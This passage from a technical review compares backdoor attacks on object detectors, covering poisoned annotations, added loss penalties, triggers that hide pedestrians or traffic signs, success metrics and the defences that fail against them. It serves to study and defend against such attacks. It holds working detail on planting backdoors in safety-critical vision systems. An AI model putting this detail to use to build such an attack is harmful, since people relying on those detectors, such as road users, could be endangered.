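$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y\big) + w_2\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

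where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is an extra loss that is low when the detector fails on triggered images, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ balance the two parts. The list for the example image still has its three true lines. With an ordinary loss, such an image would teach the detector to find the people and the car despite the trigger, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. The backdoor therefore comes entirely from the changed loss, and somebody who can only add data could not carry out this attack as described.

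An attacker who can only poison the training data could still pursue a goal similar to BLINDING's, for example by deleting every annotation from the triggered images. Zhang and colleagues compared BLINDING, which changes the training loss, with an adapted version of Luo and colleagues' attack, which poisons the annotations. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, BLINDING lowered the mAP on triggered images to 6.6. The adapted attack was less effective but still did serious damage, lowering the mAP to 16.6.

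SPONGE's loss rewards the detector for counting more regions of the image as objects, giving them class scores high enough to pass the confidence filter, and making their boxes small. Small boxes overlap less, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes fewer of them and makes more comparisons. If no boxes overlap, NMS compares every pair of candidates, which is $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ candidates, or about 500,000 for 1,000. This growth is quadratic, although Zhang and colleagues call it factorial. BLINDING's loss trains the detector to treat regions as background and to spread out the class probabilities so that no class gets a high score.

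On COCO's strict mAP, their results were as follows:

| Detector and attack | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, benign | 37.4 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, SPONGE | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, BLINDING | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv5, benign | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| YOLOv5, SPONGE | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv5, BLINDING | 34.1 | 8.5 |

BLINDING only partly blinds the detectors. With the more lenient mAP@0.5, the attacked detectors scored between 14.2 and 28.4 across COCO and VOC, so they still found some of the objects.

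SPONGE also slows the detector. Zhang and colleagues put the average delay at roughly 7 to 10 times the normal processing time, but their averages mix graphics cards with a much slower CPU. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, YOLOv5 took 114.3 milliseconds to process a triggered COCO image instead of 5.1, about 22 times as long. A system that needs 30 frames a second would fall behind at that speed, even if a later step removed the false boxes.

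Later papers describe these attacks inconsistently. Wang and colleagues write that a single backdoor of this kind causes misclassification, disappearance and false objects at once, but Zhang and colleagues designed two separate attacks with nearly opposite effects. Liu and colleagues' comparison table lists Detector Collapse as having no untargeted goal and generating no false objects, which is hard to reconcile with the SPONGE attack.

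### Disappearance as misclassification into "background"

Most of what a detector examines in an image is not an object. For each candidate box it has to decide between the known classes and "nothing here", which the literature calls background. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this makes disappearance a special case of regional misclassification, with background as the class the attacker wants. If $c$ is an object's class and $b$ its box, the attacker replaces

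$$(c,\, b) \;\rightarrow\; (t,\, b)$$

where $t$ is an ordinary class such as "person" for misclassification, and background for disappearance.

During training, if person A is annotated, the loss pushes candidates that fit A's box towards the class "person". If the attacker deletes that annotation, those candidates no longer match anything in the list, and the loss treats them like candidates over sky or road. The detector learns to classify a person with a trigger as background.

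An attacker can make a detector miss objects without changing any annotations. In *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023), the attacker puts triggers on empty parts of training images, where there is nothing to annotate. When Dunnett and colleagues tested this attack on COCO with triggers the same size as in training, it hid between 51% and 62% of the objects, depending on the detector.

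Hiding an object is equivalent to having it classified as background in the classification part of the loss, but the equivalence is looser elsewhere. Some detectors, including Faster R-CNN, have an explicit background output that can score higher than the object classes. YOLO models don't, and a candidate counts as background if all its class scores are low. To make a YOLO model label a car as a person, the attacker has to lower the car score and raise the person score, but to hide the car they only have to keep every score low. Background also has no location, so the detector has no box to learn when a car's annotation is deleted, whereas it still learns where to draw the box when the car is relabelled.

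Relabelling an object also affects training more strongly than deleting its annotation. In the example image, a relabelled car is one of three annotated objects, while a deleted car adds a few background candidates to the thousands already there. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this dilutes the attacker's influence and makes disappearance consistently harder to achieve through poisoned data than regional misclassification.

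Their own results only partly support this. When they poisoned COCO without changing the loss, regional misclassification produced the chosen class for more than 99% of triggered objects on all three detectors they tested. By that standard it is much easier. But a successful disappearance requires the true class to go away, and the comparison looks different if misclassification has to meet the same condition:

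| Detector | True class gone after relabelling | True class gone after deleting the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS (one-stage) | 24% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 55% | 40% |
| DINO (transformer-based) | 42% | 97% |

Deleting the annotation worked better on two of the three detectors. The comparison is rough because the two attacks used different poisoning rates, which were also calculated differently. Still, it suggests that removing the true class is difficult under either goal, and that the difficulty depends heavily on the detector. DINO, like DETR, matches each object to a single prediction during training, so the attacker may have only one prediction to suppress. FCOS and Faster R-CNN train several overlapping predictions for the same object, and any one of them can reveal its true class.

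### What the attacker has to know

All of the BadDet goals require the attacker to choose a class that the finished detector will have. An attacker who poisons an annotated dataset can find the classes in the annotations, and a malicious trainer already knows them. The attacker can be less certain of the finished detector's classes if the victim later fine-tunes the model on other data (both of Chan and colleagues' misclassification attacks largely failed after such fine-tuning). Luo and colleagues' attack and the two scene-level attacks don't require the attacker to choose a class.

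The attacker's goals also differ in what they require in the scene. Regional misclassification and both kinds of disappearance need the trigger on the object, so the attacker must be able to put a sticker on the car, or get the person to wear or carry something. Generation needs no object in the scene, but the attacker must choose the size of the false box during training. A false person 30 pixels wide may appear close in one camera's image and far away in another's, and a car might not brake for a distant person.

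Global misclassification relabels objects, so it would have no effect on an image of an empty road. BLINDING would also have no effect there, but SPONGE could presumably still fill the output with false boxes.

The trigger's position in the image can also affect whether the attack works. Liu and colleagues trained a DETR model to relabel every object as "person" when a trigger appeared in the top-left corner. When they moved the trigger across 144 positions covering the whole image, the average success rate was only about 4%. An attacker using that backdoor would have to know exactly where the trigger would appear in the camera's view, which is hardly possible with a moving car.

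Training can remove much of this restriction. When Chan and colleagues put the trigger at random positions during both training and testing, global misclassification on Faster R-CNN still worked for 58.9% of objects, compared with 61.5% for a trigger fixed in the corner. Zhang and colleagues also tested their scene-level attacks with one randomly placed trigger per image. The attacker has to plan for this before training, because they can't add new trigger positions once the victim has the detector.

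## How the threat model differs from that for image classifiers

The levels of attacker control are the same for detectors as for classifiers. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for testing finished detectors for backdoors, describes its threat model as similar to that of earlier work on classifiers and gives the attacker full control of training. The threat models differ because a detector outputs a list of boxes rather than a single label, which gives the attacker more ways to succeed and makes success harder to measure.

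### The BadNets baseline

The usual reference point for classifiers is the threat model of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. It has two parties, a user who wants a neural network and a trainer who supplies it. In the main scenario, the user specifies the architecture and the trainer returns the weights. The user keeps some validation images that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on them reaches a target $a^*$:

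$$\mathcal{A}(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

The trainer may do anything that passes this test. Gu and colleagues list adding poisoned samples with false labels, changing the learning rate or batch size, and setting the weights by hand. In a related scenario, the user downloads a trained model from an online repository and retrains part of it for a new task.

The attacker in BadNets is a malicious trainer. Gu and colleagues point out that earlier research on data poisoning assumed an attacker who could influence only part of the data. They drop this assumption because companies often outsource the training of large networks. Chan and colleagues follow BadNets but assume an attacker who can only poison the data, which is roughly the assumption that Gu and colleagues dropped.

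The confusion probably arises because Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set, which an outsider could also try. But they sometimes used powers that an outsider lacks. In their experiments with handwritten digits, some attacks worked only after they changed the step size or the batch size, and in an experiment with traffic signs they strengthened the backdoor by multiplying selected weights by up to 100. Chan and colleagues' citation is therefore fair for the poisoning technique but inaccurate for the threat model.

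BadNets also contains an attack on a detector. Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on US traffic signs and made it classify more than 90% of stop signs bearing a sticker as speed-limit signs. But they scored it like a classifier, by the share of signs that received each class. They didn't report mAP or count the signs that the model missed or reported under two classes. So Chan and colleagues' claim that nobody had explored backdoors in detectors is a little too strong, although BadNets had no attacks that add or remove boxes.

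### One label against many boxes

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns only the class with the highest score. Making the attacker's class score highest therefore also prevents the classifier from returning the true class, so the attacker has only one condition to meet.

For a detector, *ODSCAN* needs two. Let $f(T(x))$ be the final list of detections for an image with a trigger, $b$ and $y$ the box and class of the object under attack, and $b'$ and $t$ the box and class that the attacker wants to see:

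$$(b, y) \notin f(T(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad (b', t) \in f(T(x))$$

When an image classifier outputs the attacker's target class, it no longer outputs the true class. In an object detector, either change can happen alone. If the detector loses the true box and outputs nothing in its place, the object has disappeared. If it outputs a new box over empty road, it has generated an object. Misclassification requires both changes, with the new box $b'$ equal to the true box $b$.

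The attacker can also set $t = y$ and shift the original box to one side to get $b'$, so the detector reports the right class in the wrong place. TrojAI's backdoor-scanning competition included this "localization attack" in its thirteenth round.

A classifier with a fixed set of labels can't fail in most of these ways. It can call a person a car, but it can't leave the person out, add a second one or put them in the wrong place. (Its designers could add a class for "nothing of interest", but that label would apply to the whole picture.)

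ODSCAN isn't entirely consistent in how it defines misclassification. Its separate definition of that attack requires only that the new class appear in the object's box, while the general definition above also requires that the true class disappear. A detector that reports both classes therefore meets the separate definition but not the general one.

A detector outputs many boxes for each image, and an attacker may want only some of them to be wrong. If the trigger is on a car, for example, the attacker may want the detector to find the people beside it as usual, because widespread failures would attract attention. This concern doesn't arise with an image classifier that outputs a single label for the whole image.

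### Where the trigger sits and how large it is

In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, the trigger was always in the bottom right corner, and each image had only one label for it to affect. Someone attacking a detector must also choose whether the trigger affects the object it touches, the objects in the surrounding region or everything in view. The model has to learn this link between the trigger and the objects during training, which Chan and colleagues give as one reason why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers.

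*ODSCAN* reports that a trigger far from its victim rarely causes consistent misbehaviour across many scenes, but Chan and colleagues' global attack often succeeded with a trigger in the corner of the image.

Objects also appear at different distances, and a sticker on an object shrinks along with it. Gu and colleagues already dealt with this for traffic signs by scaling the sticker to each sign's box, but they had no data on the sign's angle. In the digit networks, they found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, which they attributed partly to the varying scales and angles.

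Rules about trigger size can exclude many objects from a test. Dunnett and colleagues make the trigger a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels, and drop any trigger below 4 pixels. Objects whose shorter side is under 40 pixels therefore never get a trigger, so the results don't cover small or distant objects. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) tests only objects at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger, which means at least 150 by 150 pixels for its standard 30-pixel trigger.

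Chan and colleagues moved the trigger to random points inside the object's box, in both training and testing, so Dunnett and colleagues aren't quite right that all earlier attacks tested just one fixed trigger position. Moving the trigger barely changed the success rate on Faster R-CNN, which went from 88.2% to 88.3% for regional misclassification and from 67.3% to 67.8% for disappearance.

### Counting poisoned images or poisoned objects

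Each image in a classifier's dataset has one label, so poisoning 1% of the images affects 1% of the labels. For detectors, the meaning of a poisoning rate depends on what is counted, and Dunnett and colleagues found when reimplementing several attacks that the papers counted different things. In their version of BadDet, each poisoned image contains exactly one poisoned object. Luo and colleagues count objects, so a rate of 100% means that every object that can carry a trigger is poisoned. Cheng and colleagues count images but put several triggers in each poisoned image. In Morph, an attack that pastes extra objects into empty parts of a scene, the rate is the probability of filling each empty cell.

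A tiny share of images can also include every example of a class. For their generation attack, Cheng and colleagues put a trigger on all the hair dryers in COCO. They report a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or about 190 images. In their survey of classifiers, Guo and colleagues define a separate class poisoning ratio:

$$\beta_k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned},k}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned},k}| + |\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean},k}|}$$

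where $k$ is the class. If we count objects instead of images, this ratio is 100% for hair dryers. An inspector who draws images at random would have to look at about 600 to expect one poisoned image, while an inspector who goes through the dataset class by class would find the triggers as soon as they reached the hair dryers.

### Poisoning without changing any annotation

Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels unchanged, are difficult to carry out against classifiers. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that in the original 2019 version, the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class, altering them with adversarial perturbations or a generative model.

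The alteration matters because the model can learn to classify a correctly labelled picture of a dog from the dog itself, without relying on the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes these attacks as interfering with the model's internal features to compensate for the missing false label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* reports that they generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often, although the 2025 survey mentions an attack with high success at very small poisoning rates.

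Detectors give this attacker an easier route. Large parts of a training image have no annotation, and the detector learns from those parts too. In the YOLO loss that Cheng and colleagues use to explain the attack, the target for a box's confidence is zero where there is no object, and the loss includes the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} = \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}_{ij}^{\text{noobj}}\,(C_{ij} - 0)^2$$

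Here $C_{ij}$ is the predicted confidence of box $j$ in grid cell $i$, $\lambda$ is a weighting factor, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{ij}^{\text{noobj}}$ is 1 if that box is not responsible for any object.

Suppose the attacker puts a trigger on empty road in a training image. The annotation file correctly lists no object there, so training pushes the confidence at that spot towards zero, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with background. When the trigger appears on a person, the confidence for the person drops and the box disappears. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network learns not to propose regions that contain the trigger.

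The generation attack is closer to a clean-label attack on a classifier. The attacker puts triggers on correctly annotated hair dryers, and the trained detector predicts a hair dryer wherever the trigger appears. Only the disappearance attack relies on unannotated background, which a classifier's training images don't have.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the network also learned the disappearance backdoor sooner, reaching a high success rate after one pass through the data. They suspect that the network associates a trigger more easily with the simple textures of sky, walls and water than with the complex features of a particular kind of object.

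Cheng and colleagues' attacker needs less control than the one in BadDet. A trainer who discarded all the supplied annotations and had the images relabelled would undo BadDet's deletions and false classes, but not Cheng and colleagues' attack, because honest annotators would produce the same annotations. Checking for missing boxes wouldn't help either. (Luo and colleagues argue that a missing box looks like an ordinary mistake, while Cheng and colleagues think an inspector would easily notice it.) But anyone who looked at the poisoned images in the main disappearance experiments could see the five opaque patches of noise scattered over each background.

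The attack success rates on COCO were as follows:

| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | Disappearance | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues report more than 92% success with 5% of the images poisoned, but that result is for YOLOv3. Success on YOLOv3 fell to 43.9% when they poisoned 1% of the images. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, they poisoned every training image. The publisher of an entire dataset could do this, but someone who contributes a few pictures could not, so these two disappearance results don't support the usual assumption that a data-only attacker needs to poison only a small part of the dataset. The backdoored models' mAP on clean images stayed within 0.9 points of that of the benign models.

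In later tests, Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to the object instead of keeping it at its training size. The share of hidden objects fell from the 51–62% given earlier to 38% on Faster R-CNN, 33% on FCOS and 32% on DINO.

Training with background triggers of random sizes raised these figures to 62%, 55% and 80%, so the original attack seems to depend heavily on the trigger size used in training. However, Dunnett and colleagues did not repeat the original attack on any YOLO model, where it had hidden the most objects. Training with random sizes also lowered the clean mAP on DINO to 38.5, compared with 50.4 for the benign model, and a buyer would probably notice such a loss.

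### Attack success rate and true detection rate

Guo and colleagues measure a classifier's attack success rate (ASR) by adding the trigger to test images from every class except the attacker's target class. The ASR is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class. Because the model gives each image only one label, it does not output the true label when the attack succeeds.

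Dunnett and colleagues test a detector one object at a time. For each of $N$ objects they make a copy of the image in which only that object carries the trigger. Let $b_i$ and $y_i$ be the object's true box and class, $t$ the attacker's class and $D_i$ the list of final detections. For misclassification, the two rates are

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } (b,c) \in D_i \text{ has } c = t \text{ and } \text{IoU}(b,b_i) \geq 0.5\big]$$

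$$\text{TDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } (b,c) \in D_i \text{ has } c = y_i \text{ and } \text{IoU}(b,b_i) \geq 0.5\big]$$

The true detection rate (TDR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class. For disappearance attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it no longer finds under their correct class, so it equals 1 − TDR.

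A toy case shows why misclassification needs both rates. Take the person whose box has its corners at (100, 200) and (160, 380), and suppose the attacker wants the detector to see a car. With the trigger in place, the detector returns two boxes:

- car, confidence 0.90, box 96, 200, 160, 380
- person, confidence 0.70, box 102, 204, 160, 380

The two boxes have IoUs of 0.94 and 0.95 with the true box and 0.89 with each other. Both survive non-maximum suppression (NMS) despite this overlap because their classes differ. In its usual form, which *ODSCAN* sets out, NMS deletes a box only if a higher-scoring box of the same class overlaps it.

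This is a success under the ASR, because there is a "car" box where the person stands, but under the TDR the person is still found. A vehicle that brakes for every detected person would still brake. If the user's software ran NMS without regard to class, it would delete the "person" box and complete the attack, so the outcome can depend on a setting that the attacker doesn't control.

If the ASR across a test set is $a$ and the TDR is $d$, the detector reports at least a fraction $a + d - 1$ of the triggered objects under both classes. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated BadDet's regional misclassification on FCOS, the rates were 99% and 76%, so the detector reported at least three quarters of the triggered objects twice. The corresponding rates for a classifier cannot add up to more than 100%.

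Papers on disappearance attacks differ in which objects they count. For example, in a test set with 100 people, a detector might find 80 without triggers, but only 20 of those 80 when everyone carries a trigger.

| What counts as success | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| People who vanished, out of all annotated people (Chan and colleagues) | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| People who vanished, out of those found without the trigger (Cheng and colleagues) | 60 / 80 | 75% |
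| Everyone the detector misses, out of all annotated people | 80 / 100 | 80% |

The last rule counts the detector's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attacker. Dunnett and colleagues say they follow Cheng and colleagues, but their written definition matches this rule. However, one of their results on traffic signs is exactly 0.00%, which suggests that they left out the signs the detector would have missed anyway.

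A box that has moved can also count as a disappearance. If the detector still reports the person but draws the box half a width too far to the right, the IoU is only 1/3. These definitions would count the person as gone, even though a vehicle would still receive a detection of a person close by. Dunnett and colleagues tested their attack at IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and found that both rates stayed stable up to 0.8. They would have needed a threshold below 0.5 to find boxes that had moved this far.

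Neither rate measures the effect on other objects in the image. A trigger that hides one car could have the same ASR as one that also hides everyone around it.

### Why a fall in mAP is poor evidence of disappearance

Luo and colleagues judged their disappearance attack by the fall in mAP on images with triggers. Missing objects lower mAP, but so do duplicate boxes, wrong classes and badly placed boxes.

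If a lower average precision is taken to mean a stronger disappearance backdoor, a detector that hides nobody can be rated as more strongly backdoored than one that hides most of its targets. Suppose ten people carry triggers. One backdoored detector finds all ten with a confidence of 0.6, but also draws two false "person" boxes next to each of them with a confidence of 0.9. The evaluator sorts detections by confidence, so the 20 false ones come before the 10 correct ones. Precision never rises above 10/30, so the average precision for people is at most 33%. Another detector misses six of the ten people and finds the other four without any false boxes. Its precision is 100% up to a recall of 40%, which gives an average precision of 40%.

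Dunnett and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated Luo and colleagues' attack. On FCOS, the mAP on triggered images was 4.9 and the ASR was 29%. On DINO, the mAP was 0.2 and the ASR was 98%. Both mAP scores are close to zero, even though FCOS still found most of the objects and DINO found almost none.

Overall mAP can also hide the loss of a single class, as noted earlier. Chan and colleagues' attack on people, tested with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, cut the average precision for "person" from 76.6 to 27.1 but the overall mAP only from 76.7 to 74.5. (Dunnett and colleagues criticise BadDet for relying on mAP here, but Chan and colleagues reported an ASR as well.)

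For a scene-level attack, mAP is a more reasonable measure, because the attacker wants the output to be useless and may not care how. However, it doesn't distinguish an empty output from one with many false boxes. Wang and colleagues required their backdoored detectors to have a very low mAP under attack, which guarantees that the detectors fail badly when the trigger is present, but not that objects disappear.

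### Defences that expect a single label

Many defences for classifiers assume that each image has one label. One example is trigger inversion, a common way to scan a trained model for backdoors. For each class, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. The search adjusts the pattern step by step to raise that class's score in the single list of scores the model outputs for each image. If a very small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

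A detector has thousands of such lists, one for each candidate box, and the defender doesn't know which of them the attack changes. *ODSCAN* counts the possibilities. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about 2 billion possible rectangles. If $B$ is that number and $N$ the number of classes, a naive search has to consider on the order of

$$N \times B \times B$$

combinations of a class, a place for the trigger and a box for the attack to produce. NMS adds a further difficulty because it either keeps a box or deletes it, which gives the search no gradual improvement to follow. A scanner that tries only the classes on the label list also never tries "background", so it doesn't look for disappearance at all.

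In TrojAI's tenth round, several classifier scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed 10 minutes. Six scanners that ODSCAN's developers adapted from classifiers reached an average accuracy of 0.61 on a set in which about half the models were clean. Guessing would give about 0.5. (Their own scanner works on the candidate boxes before NMS, each of which does have a single list of class scores.)

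Defences that check images during use have a similar problem. STRIP, a method from 2019, blends other pictures into the input and measures the entropy of the classifier's output, which is higher when the class probabilities are more spread out. Entropy is high for a clean image, but a trigger tends to keep the output at the attacker's class, so entropy stays low.

Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP by averaging the entropy over all the boxes in an image. When the threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, at least 30% of triggered images went undetected for each of their four attacks. The averaging may be part of the reason, since one affected box among eight contributes only an eighth of the result. Disappearance attacks pose a different problem because the trigger weakens the evidence for the true class without adding evidence for another. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the entropy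 to rise, whereas STRIP detects triggers by a fall in entropy.

Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't depend on the form of the model's output, so Dunnett and colleagues could apply it to detectors without redesigning it. They fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign detectors on small sets of clean images, but in most cases the backdoors still worked.

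## What control of training adds to poisoned data

In their January 2026 paper on BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues ran data-only attacks and a full-control attack on the same detectors, which is the most direct test of whether poisoned data is enough. They conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable, but their results support this for some detectors and contradict it for others.

### The extra term in BadDet+

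An attacker who can only poison data may delete or relabel a box, but then depends on the standard loss to teach the detector the rest. BadDet+ poisons data in the same way and also adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{P}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the ordinary detection loss and $\lambda$ weights the penalty $\mathcal{P}$. The penalty applies only to candidate boxes that overlap strongly with an object carrying the trigger. It grows with the box's score for the object's true class and fades once that score drops below a set level.

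The penalty only suppresses the true class, and the poisoned annotation determines what replaces it. The ordinary loss trains the detector to predict the new class if the attacker has relabelled the object, or background if they have deleted the annotation. The same penalty therefore works for both misclassification and disappearance.

An attacker who only supplies data can't add this penalty term. An annotation can train the detector to find a car in a certain place, but it can't penalize the detector for also finding a person there. To compute the penalty, the training code needs labels showing which objects carry triggers and their true classes, as well as the candidate boxes at every step. The penalty adds little computing time. Dunnett and colleagues measured about 12 additional minutes per pass through COCO for YOLOv5, and 2 minutes or less for the other three detectors.

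They also argue mathematically that the penalty is enough to create a backdoor and leaves clean predictions unchanged "to first order". The argument assumes a linear final layer, a convex loss and trigger features that are uncorrelated with those of ordinary objects. They offer it as intuition, and it does not guarantee clean accuracy in practice, since one of their detectors lost about six points of clean mAP.

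### Results on COCO

The experiments on COCO used the detectors FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO. The trigger was a blue square in the centre of the object. For disappearance, the attacks used for comparison that only poison data were those of Luo and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues, and the variants described earlier that delete annotations or vary the trigger size. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with mAP on clean images in brackets.

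| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign model) | – (39.2) | – (37.0) | – (50.4) |
| BadDet+ | 96.95% (38.0) | 98.46% (36.1) | 97.60% (44.4) |
| Luo and colleagues | 28.65% (37.6) | 44.36% (20.4) | 97.89% (41.6) |
| Luo and colleagues, annotations deleted | 35.13% (37.3) | 39.65% (36.6) | 97.43% (38.0) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 33.36% (35.3) | 38.23% (35.7) | 32.16% (44.1) |
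| Cheng and colleagues, random trigger sizes | 55.24% (35.5) | 61.94% (35.1) | 79.92% (38.5) |

On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, BadDet+ hid nearly every object, while the best data-only method hid a little over half. On DINO, both versions of Luo and colleagues' attack hid objects as well as BadDet+ did. The penalty's only advantage there was on clean images, where BadDet+ scored about 3 points higher than one version and 6 points higher than the other.

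A buyer might notice something wrong with the DINO model backdoored by BadDet+, because its clean mAP was 6 points below the benign model's, a large gap for a detector with published benchmark scores. BadDet+ lowered clean mAP by only about a point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

For misclassification, the competitor was BadDet, the data-only attack of Chan and colleagues. The true detection rate (TDR), which shows how often the correct class remained, is essential here:

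| Detector | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet: clean mAP | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR | BadDet+: clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 36.1 | 99.28% | 2.78% | 38.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 35.0 | 99.45% | 3.18% | 36.2 |
| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 46.1 | 97.27% | 1.54% | 44.7 |

The penalty in BadDet+ does not raise the attack success rate (ASR), and it lowers the rate slightly on DINO. But BadDet+ replaced the true label, whereas BadDet often added a false label and left the true one in place, a difference that ASR does not measure.

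### Would more poisoned data close the gap?

BadDet+ used a poisoning rate of 50%, while the other attacks kept the default rates from their original papers, so the two tables don't isolate the effect of the penalty. BadDet and BadDet+ both poison one object per image, which makes their rates comparable. Chan and colleagues originally used 30% for misclassification with BadDet. If BadDet kept that rate here, BadDet+ had two-thirds more poisoned images to learn from.

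For disappearance, BadDet+ may have poisoned fewer objects than Luo and colleagues' attack, so its higher poisoning rate may not have been an advantage. BadDet+ poisoned one object per image in 50% of the images. COCO has 7 objects per image on average, so that is about 7% of all objects. Dunnett and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues' attack poisoned 25% of the objects large enough to carry a trigger. If at least 29% of all objects were that large, this attack would poison more objects than BadDet+ did.

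The paper also runs a better test, varying the poisoning rate for each attack on a dataset of traffic signs with triggers in random positions. With more poisoning, Luo and colleagues' attack hid more signs but also damaged clean mAP, and on FCOS it didn't come close to BadDet+ at any poisoning rate. BadDet's duplicate detections persisted on FCOS and Faster R-CNN even when the rate was 100%. BadDet+ became steadily better at making signs disappear as the rate rose to about 30%, then levelled off, so it didn't need the full 50%.

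The poisoning rate therefore probably does not explain most of the gap on FCOS and Faster R-CNN. But the test covered only traffic signs and left out Cheng and colleagues' attack, whose random-size version was the strongest data-only method on those two detectors on COCO.

The training schedule may also have differed. For BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues trained a benign detector further on poisoned data, at a tenth of the usual learning rate on COCO. They describe this procedure only for BadDet+. If the other attacks used ordinary training runs, the schedule could account for some of the difference in clean mAP, and perhaps in ASR. A malicious trainer also controls the schedule, so the case that control of training helps would still hold, but the penalty would explain less of the difference.

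### Traffic signs, on file and in photographs

The traffic-sign experiments used the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset and added a fourth detector, YOLOv5. The researchers also tested the trained detectors on photographs from the earlier paper on Morph, which show signs with physical triggers attached, to see whether the backdoors would work on real triggers. The table gives the ASR for disappearance, averaged over three fixed trigger placements. Its data-only attack is the version of Luo and colleagues' attack that deletes annotations.

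| Detector | BadDet+, digital trigger | BadDet+, photographs | Data-only, digital trigger | Data-only, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 35.5% |

BadDet+ weakened considerably on the photographs, but the data-only attack weakened more. On Faster R-CNN, the data-only attack hid almost nothing even with digital triggers. Morph, which poisons data with pasted-in objects, reached 50.7% on the photographs with YOLOv5, so the best data-only result for that detector is closer to BadDet+ than it appears in the table.

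Misclassification on Faster R-CNN is the clearest case of a backdoor that scores well but fails in practice. With BadDet, the detector reported the attacker's class for 94% of the photographed signs, but it also reported the correct class for 99% of them. BadDet+ reduced the share of signs still reported with the correct class to 27%.

Triggers in random positions were harder for every method. With digital triggers, BadDet+ still hid 84% to 92% of the signs, depending on the detector. The square's colour made little difference in tests with FCOS and DINO, and the original blue was often the least effective.

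Control of training can also help a backdoor work on images captured by a camera. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that a method it calls malicious adversarial training makes the backdoor more robust to physical changes.

### Where poisoned data is enough

YOLOv5 is the clearest exception to the claim that misclassification needs control of training. On the traffic-sign dataset with fixed trigger placements, BadDet reached an ASR of 96.6% and a TDR of 3.1%, while BadDet+ reached 92.0% and 7.5%. BadDet also had a higher ASR on the photographs, at 82.1% against 67.7%. BadDet+ did better only on clean mAP, with 57.8 against 56.3 for BadDet and 60.9 for the benign model.

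Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to YOLOv5's classification loss. It scores each class separately and already penalizes even a modest leftover probability for the true class, so their penalty duplicates this effect and may push the scores to extremes. FCOS and DINO use a loss that gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right, so the penalty has more effect. They conclude that the best weight for the penalty on YOLOv5 is zero, which reduces BadDet+ to BadDet.

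An appendix to their paper states that BadDet works only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only when the poisoning rate exceeds 50%. This seems to conflict with the YOLOv5 result above, which was obtained at BadDet's default poisoning rate, presumably the original 30%.

The results for DINO also contradict the stronger statement that disappearance attacks need changes to the training itself. Deleting annotations hid 97% of objects on COCO and 94% of digitally triggered traffic signs. On the traffic signs, it even left DINO with a higher clean mAP than BadDet+ did (56.3 against 53.2). An attacker who can only poison the data therefore loses very little if the victim trains DINO, but the same data would probably be much less effective if the victim used Faster R-CNN.

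### The same photographs with and without control

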